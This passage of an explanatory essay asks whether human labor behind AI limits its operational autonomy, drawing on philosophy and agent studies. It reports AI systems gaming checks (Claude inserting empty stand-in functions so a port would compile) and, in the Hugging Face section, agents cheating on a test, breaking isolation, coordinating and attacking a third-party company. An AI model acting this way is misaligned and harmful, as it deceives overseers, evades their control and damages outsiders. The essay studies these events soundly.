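According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill required at least one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles, or 1,000 workers for a fleet of 3,000. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* opposed the bill and objected that such a ratio ignores how many requests the cars make per hour, trip or mile. The objection is fair, but lawmakers can't base a staffing rule on request rates that companies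 keep secret. The summary of the final law includes no such ratio, but it does include a requirement for enough communications capacity to handle the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions.

The earlier version also required remote drivers and remote assistants to be in the United States. According to its summary, the final law applies that rule only to remote drivers, who control the cars, so Waymo could apparently keep its remote assistants, who give advice, in the Philippines.

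The law may still provide some evidence of how much driverless cars depend on remote helpers. According to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), companies will have to give the state quarterly records of how they respond when vehicles get stuck or block traffic, and the state will publish statistics for each manufacturer. The statistics could show how often remote help fails to get a car moving, but they would leave out every trip where a remote agent solved the problem.

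## Whether human origins limit how independently a system acts

A driverless car that never asked for remote help would still owe its driving to people. Engineers wrote its software, and at Motional remote agents reviewed some of the paths in the training data. Critics sometimes treat a debt like this as proof that no AI system acts independently, however rarely anyone steps in. Kirk's view that AI only appears independent leans this way. Spelled out, the argument is short:

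1. Human labor produced the system's abilities.
2. Whatever owes its abilities to others' labor does not act on its own.
3. So the system does not act on its own.

Premise 1 is reasonable, since even a game program that teaches itself needs people to write its algorithm and choose what to reward. Premise 2 depends on what "on its own" means. If it means "without any human labor, past or present", the conclusion repeats premise 1. The argument can add something new only if it is about operational autonomy, which depends only on help during the task.

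### A baker, a thermostat and two identical models

Suppose an apprentice learns everything she knows about bread from one baker. After he retires, she bakes alone. Premise 2 implies she isn't baking on her own, which is plainly false.

A defender could answer that the old baker didn't give her all her abilities. She arrived with hands, a sense of smell and some willingness to work early hours. So perhaps premise 2 should cover only things that owe all their abilities to other people's labor.

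A thermostat meets that stricter description. People designed it, built it and set it to 18 degrees, but in an empty house it still turns on the heating without help when the temperature drops. Some people will object that a thermostat doesn't act at all. *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023) calls it a "dumb" object because it blindly follows precise rules. That may be right, but the objection is to the thermostat's simplicity, which would be the same if it had somehow formed without a manufacturer.

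The cleanest way to test whether human origins limit a system's independence is to change only its origin. A thought experiment can do this with two identical files of model weights. A company produced the first by training a model on answers that human raters had scored. The second appeared when a faulty disk filled itself with random digits that happened to match. Such a match will never happen. For a model with 1.3 billion weights, like the smaller version of InstructGPT, and 16 binary digits per weight, the odds are one in a number more than six billion digits long.

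If we load both files onto identical servers with the same tools and ask each model to prepare the same slides, the two are equally likely to search the web, draft a good title or get stuck on a chart. If the trained model needs a person's help in one job out of ten, so does its twin. Premise 2 implies that only the chance-made model works on its own, but there is no task that it can do alone and the trained model can't, so premise 2 is false of operational autonomy.

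The comparison uses a miracle only to keep everything else equal, as a controlled experiment would, though a critic may distrust it for needing one. The miracle's improbability also supports something the critic cares about, because it shows how much people's work explains the model's existence.

### The reply as a formula

The comparison of the twins rests on a general claim about probability:

P(behavior | weights, inputs, surroundings, history) = P(behavior | weights, inputs, surroundings)

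In words, once we know a system's weights, its inputs and its surroundings, learning its history doesn't change how likely it is to behave in a given way. The terms need some explanation:

- **P( … | … )** is the probability of whatever stands before the bar, given whatever stands after it. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the formula compares probabilities and not single answers.
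- **Behavior** is what the system does next, such as writing a sentence, using a tool or asking for help.
- **Weights** are the numbers that training has set, together with the network design that gives them their role.
- **Inputs** are everything the model receives during the task, including the request, the standing instructions, search results and saved notes.
- **Surroundings** are the scaffolding, tools, hardware and permissions, along with any people who help while the system runs.
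- **History** is how the weights came to have their values, including who wrote the text, who rated the answers and what they earned.

Statisticians call this relationship conditional independence. History still has an effect. Training on raters' choices made the brisk reply to the nervous presenter rarer by changing the weights. But any model with the new weights is just as likely to open with the brisk reply in the same conditions, whether raters or a broken disk produced those weights.

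The formula would fail if the past could affect the system by some route other than the weights, the inputs and the surroundings, but such a route is hard to think of. If a user saved a note last week, the note is an input today. If the company still pays someone to correct the model's answers, that person is part of the surroundings. So the formula is true almost by construction, and it applies equally to the apprentice baker if we replace the weights with the state of her brain and body. Critics can use it to decide where to look for limits. If a system's origins limit what it can do unaided, they must have left a limit in the weights, the inputs or the surroundings, where researchers can test for it.

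The formula also doesn't show that any system is autonomous. It holds even for the humanoid robot that hugged a speaker on stage, because the robot's hidden operator is part of its surroundings. To measure operational autonomy, researchers would remove the people, keep the weights and inputs the same, and count how many more tasks the system fails.

### Ann, Beth and the brainwashers

Philosophers who think an agent's history matters are usually asking about responsibility. Alfred Mele holds that people govern themselves only if they acquired their values in the right way. *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2016) quotes his best-known case.

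In Mele's thought experiment, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth is as talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has thought through over years. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When he can't persuade her, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase the competing ones. Beth now loves the long hours and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, though their minds are now alike in every relevant way.

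Beth works her twelve hours with no brainwasher present, and Mele stipulates that she would reach the same conclusions as Ann on reflection. His case therefore fits the formula, since Beth's history changes how we should judge her but not what she will do next.

Mele calls a value "practically unsheddable" if the person's own psychology stops them from voluntarily creating the conditions for losing it. On his account, someone who can't shed a value, and didn't arrange to be stuck with it, has it by compulsion, and it isn't authentically theirs. They needn't have had other values first. Mele imagines a devil who creates an agent with unsheddable values already in place, and he counts those values as compelled too.

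Hakli and Mäkelä apply this to robots. Philosophers usually argue that robots can't be responsible because they lack some ability, such as feeling emotions, and roboticists answer that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä avoid that exchange by granting the robot everything, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on its values. Their argument then goes roughly like this:

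1. A robot won't do anything, or even learn, unless someone first programs in something for it to pursue, such as a reward to maximize.
2. This basic motivation guides whatever the robot learns later.
3. The robot can't shed it.
4. The robot didn't arrange to have it.
5. So the motivation is compelled, and the robot isn't properly responsible for actions that stem from it.

They contrast the robot with a soldier's son who takes on his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of bloodshed, he has a crisis, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that we could even imagine a robot changing in this way, though we find it believable of a man.

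One of the argument's two weak points is that a reward steers a model during training, whereas a finished language model can write answers without anyone or anything scoring them. It seems fair to reply, as Hakli and Mäkelä could, that training leaves habits behind, and that a model with fixed weights is even less able to shed them than the mercenary was.

The other, more serious weakness is that babies are born with hunger and a dislike of pain, which they didn't choose and can't shed. Hakli and Mäkelä can't reply that only programmers compel, because they say compulsion needn't come from an agent. They could reply that people can revise most of their other values, as the mercenary did. But they have already granted that the robot can reflect on its values and adopt the ones it thinks best supported, so it is hard to see what difference remains between the robot and a person.

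Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, defend the same conclusion and add that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't share responsibility when they work with people either. They don't claim in this paper or their 2016 one that robots need constant help. The 2016 paper compares robots with groups such as companies, which can act only through their members, whereas a robot eventually becomes "capable of acting without continuous human control". So they would reject the argument from origins if its conclusion were about operational autonomy.

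### Design as manipulation

Courtenage reaches a similar conclusion by comparing a machine's design with covert manipulation. He uses the philosopher Robert Kane's idea of "covert nonconstraining control", in which people do what they want but someone else has secretly arranged for them to want it.

Suppose X wants Y to hurt Z. If X only blocks Y's other options, Y can still be to blame, because Y may want to hurt Z anyway. But if X tampers with Y's mind so that Y can't conceive of doing anything else, Y isn't to blame. Courtenage thinks designers control machines in this second way, because they determine the beliefs and desires from which a machine chooses. Founders design companies too, but he thinks companies can still be responsible because their members have wills of their own.

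He considers two ways a machine might escape its design. It might make some choices at random, but its designers would have chosen to make it follow a random number. It might also rewrite its own code, but it would judge each change by standards that came from the original design. This second objection could excuse people too, since the mercenary's crisis must have started from something that nature or his upbringing gave him, such as a horror of blood.

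Courtenage partly allows for this by making an exception for "weak design". His example is a robot whose designers tell it only to make people happy by being happy itself, and leave it to learn how. Such a robot might be free enough to be responsible. He doesn't say how weak a design has to be, which matters a lot for current systems. His main example of a strong design is face recognition software, which can't decide to stop sorting faces. A general-purpose agent has a much looser design, which could count as either weak or strong.

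Designing an AI also differs from what happened to Beth, because the brainwashers destroyed values she had spent years forming, while a new model had no values to destroy. Another of Mele's cases removes this difference, and *Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023), a doctoral thesis, uses it as a model for the design of AI. In this case, a being called Diana knows the state of the universe and all its laws, which fix everything that will happen. She assembles a zygote, a fertilized egg, so that the man who grows from it, Ernie, will freely deliberate thirty years later and decide to do just what she wants. Like a new model, Ernie had no earlier values for his designer to override.

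Philosophers disagree about whether Ernie is responsible for what he does. According to Gudmunsen, Harry Frankfurt thinks that people are responsible for acting on motives they identify with, wherever those motives came from, so he would hold both Beth and Ernie responsible. John Martin Fischer treats the two kinds of case differently. He thinks someone whom neuroscientists manipulate as an adult isn't responsible, but someone they programmed from the beginning can be, because his way of making decisions is the only one he has ever had and is his own. Mele suggests that anyone who thinks responsibility is possible in a universe with fixed laws should hold Ernie responsible, which is awkward for Hakli and Mäkelä because they rely on Mele to reach the opposite conclusion about robots.

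### Gudmunsen's reply

If robots aren't responsible because someone else shaped them, people may not be responsible either, since genes and upbringing shape them. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that responsibility depends on the kind of shaping. Gudmunsen thinks this answer misses the point, because Hakli and Mäkelä still have to say which kind of history ordinary people have and designed agents lack.

In his thesis, he tries to supply the missing condition by proposing that an agent isn't autonomous in doing something if another agent's action is the "causal source" of it. He takes the term from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, who use it for the factor that best tracks an outcome across many circumstances. For example, you usually go home if you decide to, and usually don't if you decide against it. A flat tire may interfere, but nothing predicts the outcome better than your decision, so you are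 the source. If Diana has fixed everything that Ernie will do, she is the source of his actions.

Under this rule, only agents can undermine autonomy. Evolution and luck can't, which is how Gudmunsen avoids denying autonomy to ordinary people. Of the two identical models, the one made by chance passes because no agent's action lies behind its weights, while the trained one may fail. They would then differ in whether they could be responsible, even though they behave the same way.

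The trained model may not fail this test as clearly as Gudmunsen's general view of artificial agents suggests. When a coding agent fixes a bug, the code it writes depends mainly on the bug and the request, and a different choice by one rater during training would hardly have changed it. The developers are more plausibly the source of a general habit, such as GPT-4o's flattery, because they chose how to reward the model. So a single system could pass the test for some of its behavior and fail it for the rest.

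The thesis concludes that designed systems generally aren't autonomous, though some kinds of design might produce autonomous ones, and that letting artificial agents evolve is the most promising route to moral agency. Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, is more optimistic. He argues against Hakli and Mäkelä that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility, although some theories constrain the design much more tightly than others. He claims only that such agents are possible, so his argument doesn't show that any current chatbot is responsible for its advice.

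### Human goals and imposed values

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa argues that AI systems depend on people for their overall goals. Her example is an app that monitors users' mental health. It can learn to recognize warning signs that no programmer listed, and it can set itself smaller goals, such as getting a user to call a helpline. But its overall goal, to improve people's mental health, came from its designers. An animal's basic goals, survival and reproduction, do not come from a research program. Popa concludes that AI systems can have a minimal kind of agency but not moral responsibility.

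She uses this to answer a worry of Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that machines which learn in use create a "responsibility gap", because no one can foresee or control what they will do. One of his cases is a robot toy that learns to run around an apartment and injures a child. Popa replies that people meant the toy to entertain children without hurting them, so we can trace the failure to those who designed, tested and approved it. (How the law treats the companies involved is a separate matter.)

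This is sensible advice about where to look for blame, but nobody was steering the toy when it hit the child. Getting its purpose from people didn't limit what the toy did, and its designers' good intentions didn't prevent the accident. An agent can also pursue a human goal without help, as a courier does when she delivers someone else's parcel.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue more broadly, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, that current AI lacks both genuine agency and the fuller autonomy of a mature person. They grant that a driverless car has "basic machine autonomy", because it can choose a route without a person's input at the time. In their view, even a bacterium has genuine agency when it adjusts its movements to stay alive. They set two kinds of condition for the fuller autonomy of a mature person. Authenticity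 requires that an agent's values are its own and not the result of manipulation or oppression. Competency requires skills and attitudes, such as critical reflection and self-respect.

Formosa and colleagues compare current AI to people who grew up under severe oppression, because developers impose values on a model through training and feedback, and the model can't critically revise them. This comparison combines two separate issues: how a model got its values and whether it can revise them now. Nobody imposed values on the identical model made by chance, but if the trained model can't revise its values, the chance-made one can't either. That inability would limit both models, and researchers could look for it without knowing how either was made.

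The contrast with the bacterium has a similar problem, because evolution gave the bacterium its drive to survive and the bacterium can't revise it either. So getting a goal from outside can't disqualify AI from basic agency. Formosa and colleagues give a better reason when they say that the bacterium constantly adjusts to its environment and that AI doesn't, because it relies on static data. This describes a plain chatbot reasonably well, but it is less true of an agent that runs a search, reads the result and changes its plan, even though its weights stay fixed.

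They also claim that AI systems can't go beyond the limits of their training. Unlike the claim about authenticity, this is a prediction about behavior. They support it by citing other writers rather than measuring any system, and it could well be true of some systems and false of others.

### What history makes true and what it predicts

A forged banknote may match a real one down to the last fiber and still not be money. The central bank didn't issue it, and that fact about its past is part of what being genuine means. A baker who fails to spot the forgery will hand over the same loaf for it. History constitutes some facts about AI systems in this way. It can also be evidence for other facts, such as how often a system will fail, that it doesn't constitute. The identical models show which facts are which:

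| Question | Model trained on rated answers | Model produced by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Can it finish the slides alone? | Depends on its weights, inputs and surroundings | Exactly as often |
| Who deserves credit for its skill? | Writers, raters and engineers, among others | Nobody |
| Could it be responsible? | No, for Hakli and Mäkelä; in doubt under the rule in Gudmunsen's thesis | Still doubtful for Hakli and Mäkelä, since compulsion needs no agent; nothing in its origin rules it out for Gudmunsen |
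| Whose goals does it serve? | Its designers', on Popa's account | Nobody's, until someone puts it to use |
| Do its words mean anything? | Perhaps, through the people whose text it learned from | Disputed |
| Where is it likely to fail? | Often where its training data was thin | In the same places |

Some philosophers think that a word refers to a thing partly through past contact with it. The trained model has at least indirect contact with Paris, through people who went there and wrote about it. The chance-made model has none, so on this view its "Paris" may not refer to the city, even though it would book the same flight as the trained model.

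The last row of the table differs from the others. Thin training data makes failure likely by leaving the weights badly suited to some situations, but it doesn't make failure happen by definition. A buyer could therefore use the trained model's history to predict the mistakes of its twin, which doesn't share that history, as long as the buyer knows that the weights match.

A system's history is still useful evidence, even though under the formula it adds nothing once we know the weights. Knowing the weights in that sense means knowing what they will make the system do, and nobody can work that out by reading through billions of numbers. People who choose or regulate a system are like a doctor with a new patient. The doctor asks about a family history of heart disease because she can't yet see the arteries, and the answer matters much less once she has a good scan.

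If driverless cars trained only in sunny cities fail on about 30% of snowy trips, then 30% is a reasonable guess for an untested car with the same training. If that car then attempts 1,000 snowy trips and fails on 40, 4% is a better estimate, and its training history adds little. (These figures are invented.) The history is still useful for predicting how the car will handle conditions that nobody has tested, such as snow during a power failure.

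Predictions based on how a system was trained can also be wrong. InstructGPT, for example, sometimes followed instructions in languages that were rare in its post-training data. Researchers who study data work can identify where a system might fail, and their knowledge of who labeled what may be the best guide available before testing. But they can't conclude from it that the system will fail, much less that a person must be helping it when it succeeds.

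### Retraining and upkeep

Labor scholars often stress that companies keep changing models that are already in use, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The comparison of two fixed files leaves this out. On this objection, the file of weights is only a snapshot, and the real system is a service that people keep repairing, so their labor is ongoing.

The formula can allow for this if each term refers to a particular time, *t*:

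P(behavior at *t* | weights at *t*, inputs at *t*, surroundings at *t*, history before *t*) = P(behavior at *t* | weights at *t*, inputs at *t*, surroundings at *t*)

Each update changes the weights, and the formula then applies to the new ones. If an agent works on slides from ten at night until six in the morning and nobody intervenes, one set of weights does the whole job, and the engineers who will update the model next month haven't helped with it. But it would be false to claim that the service stayed accurate all year by itself, because engineers updated the model during that year.

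Courtenage argues that although developers can change a machine's goals, their free will never becomes part of the machine's will in the way that members' will becomes part of a company's. He concludes that retraining can't make a machine responsible. Even if he is right, a retrained model may need less help with its next task than the old one did.

Systems whose weights change while they work are harder to classify. A robot that adjusts its grip after each dropped cup, without human feedback, is learning alone. But if a person grades every attempt, and the robot would keep dropping cups without the grades, the person is both training the robot and helping it do the task. Because no single snapshot of the weights describes that job, researchers would have to repeat the whole job without the grader and count how many cups the robot drops.

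The objection is strongest when a task lasts longer than the system can run without upkeep. Imagine a filter that catches fraudulent emails but becomes unreliable within a day because fraudsters change their wording, so engineers retrain it every night. The filter sorts each email by itself, but it can't protect an inbox for a month without about thirty nights of the engineers' work. A company that sells such a filter as autonomous ought to say how long it works reliably without retraining.

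## How independently deployed AI agents act

AI companies seldom test what fails when a customer's agent runs without people, but they record how long agents work before someone steps in. Outside researchers also test agents that get little or no help. Human labor went into training all the agents in these studies, so if the argument from origins were right about operational autonomy, none of them could finish a task alone.

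### From 25 minutes to 45

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits a project's files and runs commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measures the agent's work in turns. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, stops to ask a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in early autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that the fall may be due to a surge of new users and to people having less time for hobby projects after the holidays.

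Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy. A faster model has shorter turns even if it needs no more help than before. A frozen program can also seem to be working independently until somebody notices, and 17% of the interruptions in the study happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The long turns also grew smoothly, without jumping whenever a new model came out. Anthropic infers that they grew partly because users gave Claude more freedom, and that its models could already work alone for longer than people let them. Zheng and colleagues describe the same gap between ability and permission.

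Anthropic's own staff also stepped in less often, though still several times per session on average. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which makes it less likely that they had stopped paying attention. The evidence is still fairly weak, because Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded and the users worked for the company that sells it.

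Only some human interventions provide help that the agent needs. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 7%, the user had received enough help from Claude to continue without it. Claude also stopped on its own more often than people interrupted it, and did so most often on complex tasks. About 12% of those stops were to ask for a password or some other form of access, which a more skilled agent would also have needed.

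Experienced users gave Claude more freedom but also interrupted it more often. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. The experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something went wrong.

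The study covers one company's models, and its best data comes from one product that people mostly use for programming. Anthropic also sampled nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built, and a person appeared to be involved in 73% of them. That figure is probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes wrongly identified human involvement. It could also miss people, because Anthropic can't see someone a customer pays to check an agent's work before it goes out. Even the company that runs the model therefore can't rule out a hidden worker.

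### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who makes the decisions in a coding session, which turn length doesn't show. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into planning (what to do and what counts as finished) and execution (which files to change and what code to write). People made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. This fits the earlier description of a coding agent as choosing its methods but not its task.

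Each prompt set off about ten actions on average. When the user seemed to be an expert in the subject, the average was 12, compared with five for a novice. Sessions with users of at least intermediate skill succeeded 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices, counting only successes confirmed by evidence such as a passed test. Anthropic compared sessions of similar type and value, but experts may differ from novices in ways the comparison did not account for.

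A person can contribute more to a task and also leave the agent alone for longer. An accountant who spells out exactly which rules a script must enforce contributes a lot, and those instructions give the agent less reason to come back with questions. Critics who treat human input and machine autonomy as opposite ends of one scale would misread that session.

The study leaves out non-interactive use, in which nobody exchanges messages with the agent as it works. Anthropic says such use makes up a substantial share of activity. People are probably least involved in it, so the averages may understate how much Claude does alone.

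### What a time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, gives agents software tasks to finish without human help and reports the results as a time horizon. The name misleads many readers because the horizon measures how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

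To find it, METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them. It then runs the agent on each task six times and fits a curve that relates success to the human time:

P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

- **t** is how long the task takes a skilled person.
- **h** is the agent's time horizon.
- **β** sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.
- **σ** is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 50%, so an agent has an even chance when *t* equals *h*.

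Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours and β is 1 (both numbers are invented). On the curve, its chance of success is 88% for a task that takes a person half an hour and 12% for one that takes eight hours.

METR's time horizons don't measure how long an agent runs, as its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, makes clear. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might take one hour to finish a task that takes a person five. METR estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, while the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. These figures don't conflict, because the first measures task difficulty and the second measures elapsed time.

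The 2025 paper estimated a horizon of around 110 minutes for the best models of its day and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) later re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, scored at least 16 hours, but METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. METR had added no newer model as of mid-August. Twelve hours is therefore about the longest horizon this measure can reliably give, and it may well understate what the newest agents can do.

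For the labor debate, a time horizon is better evidence than a turn length, because nobody helps the agent during the test, so an agent that passes has done the task without run-time dependence. But the tasks are tidier than most work, since they are self-contained and a program can score them. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the whole result. METR compares the times people took on these tasks to those of a new hire who doesn't know the project, since an experienced employee would often be quicker.

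A 50% success rate also hides large differences between tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon doesn't help a buyer who needs one of the tasks it always fails.

### Porting Bun

Bun is a popular set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand, and he grew tired of the resulting memory leaks and crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler catches many memory mistakes. The job took 11 days, and he estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

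Sumner didn't just type a request and leave. His account goes roughly like this:

1. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to turn Zig patterns into Rust ones, and Claude wrote the conclusions up as a guide.
2. He tried the process on three of the 1,448 files.
3. He set up automated loops, about 50 in all, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. In a typical loop, one copy wrote code, two looked for faults in it and another applied the fixes.
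4. The first full draft didn't work at all, and the loops then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors.
5. They went on to fix failing tests until Bun's whole existing test suite passed on every platform.

For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the output for problems. When he found one, he usually had Claude change the loop rather than fix the code by hand. Early on, copies of Claude kept disrupting one another's work in the shared folders, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some of the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. He added a rule telling the reviewing copies to reject long excuses for workarounds.

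Claude did the translating. The finished change added just over a million lines, which no hidden typist could have produced, since even reading them all in 11 days without sleep would mean getting through more than 60 lines a minute. But the stand-ins suggest that if Sumner had walked away after the first day, the result might have been a program that compiled but didn't work. Claude translated many single files without run-time help, but the project as a whole probably depended on Sumner's corrections.

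Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the port looking successful. Parts of his account can be checked. He lists 19 known faults that the port introduced, all since fixed, and says Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June. Willison (2026) found an unreleased Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim about Claude Code. No public evidence shows how much Sumner's supervision contributed, because nobody has repeated the port without him.

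### Where people still step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's researchers help their coding agents. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI concludes that agents "still require significant human steering", especially on complex tasks. People also set the research priorities, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

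The figure also implies that agents completed a sizable minority of those successful tasks with no intervention. Because it covers only successful tasks, it can't be used to calculate how often agents succeed without help. In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, if 40 succeeded, 22 of them with help, the agents completed 18 alone. If 80 succeeded, 44 of them with help, they completed 36 alone, though the share with help is 55% in both cases. The figure also doesn't measure how many of the interventions were necessary. The same company built the agents and measured them, using another agent to decide which tasks had succeeded.

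In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) come closer to removing human involvement. They found two groups of researchers with unpublished papers and gave each paper's central question to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models take on, and the other about detecting when data has changed too much for a certain type of model to handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, rented chips for experiments and full web access. The original researchers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

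Reviewers rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the study, nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

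People intervened three times. They patched a bug in the agents' scaffolding, extended the deadline by a day and, at the end, asked for clearer writing. The agents chose what to investigate without human help, and they chose badly. The agent working on personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small tests. When AI reviewers criticized their drafts, they added caveats but did not change direction. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

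Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had already answered the questions their own way and knew that an AI had written the work. But their preferences can't explain all the problems, since both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different scaffolding, and nearly all the same problems recurred.

These agents had a great deal of operational autonomy and could run experiments without help, but that wasn't enough for them to answer the research questions on their own. Nobody knows whether a few hours of a good supervisor's advice would have been enough. If it would, then agents like these depend on people at run time for research, even though they don't for engineering.

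### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills that did not involve Hugging Face. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that several OpenAI models had escaped the company's control during testing.

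Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack.

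People started the test, chose the tasks and supplied the tools. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given one of these. After that, according to METR, agents directed other agents. One became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, which other agents often divided up and passed on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. The attack seems to have grown out of an effort to learn how the test would be scored.

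This is strong evidence, but not proof, that no person directed the attack. In their recorded reasoning, the agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, so they weren't carrying out the test as its organizers had set it. A secret human organizer would have had to steer hundreds of agents without any sign of it appearing in that reasoning. But the investigators depended on OpenAI for their data, which was missing some of the activity. They also had to rely on AI tools they call "often-unreliable" for much of the reading.

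The agents depended on OpenAI's computers, and the attack faded on 12 July after many of their runs ended. OpenAI later shut down the service it used for training, restored it under tighter restrictions and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. People could still stop the agents, but much of their intervention came after the damage was done. Like Omohundro's chess robot, the agents could cause harm while pursuing a goal they hadn't chosen, in their case passing a test that people had given them.

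### The reply that people set the conditions

A labor critic can accept all of this and still say that the agents' independence depends on people. People wrote the tests that the agents were trying to pass, gave them their tools and decided what they could do without asking, and someone has to switch them on. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own product, writing that autonomy in practice is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product".

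This reply explains a lot. Claude Code asks for approval before each action unless the user changes the setting, so some of its short turns reflect a default that people at Anthropic chose. Sumner's loops could run for days because programmers had spent years writing tests, with over a million separate checks, that Claude could use to see whether its code worked. Without them, he would have had to find the faults some other way. At OpenAI, the impossible tasks gave agents a reason to cheat, and weak barriers between the agents let them cooperate. The company also started more batches on 10 and 11 July, and many of those agents joined in. Efforts to prevent another such attack should begin with those decisions.

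But the conditions don't explain everything the agents did. Sumner asked for code that would compile, which allowed both honest repairs and empty stand-ins. Claude chose stand-ins for some functions, and Sumner found out afterward. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents how long to explore, but the agents stopped early. OpenAI's test launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 700 are known to have attacked Hugging Face. The agents had different tasks and weren't all the same model, so comparing them is imperfect, but people set up the test for all of them, and that alone can't explain why some took part in the attack and others didn't.

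If a school sets an exam with an unanswerable question and leaves the staff office unlocked, and some pupils break in, the school has a lot to answer for. An inspector would rightly ask who wrote the question and who had the key, but would still need to know what the pupils did, because the pupils, not the teachers, broke in.

The reply doesn't disprove operational autonomy, which depends on how much help an agent gets during the task. Setting the conditions of a task counts as such help only if someone has to keep adjusting them for the work to succeed, as Sumner did with his loops.

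Researchers can measure how much the conditions matter by changing one at a time. OpenAI could repeat its test in a sealed copy of the system with every task solvable, and count how many agents still tried to cheat. If almost none did, the unsolvable tasks would explain most of the cheating attempts, and fixing those tasks would be a good remedy. If many did, something about the models themselves would have to be part of the cause.

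## Training methods that need fewer human labels

A human label is an answer or judgment that a person attaches to training data, such as a rater's choice between two replies. If human labor in training made a system less autonomous in use, methods that need fewer labels should produce systems that need less help. Developers have built several such methods since 2017. Each removes people from some part of training, but usually not the part critics mean when they say a model depends on human work.

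### What InstructGPT's raters supplied

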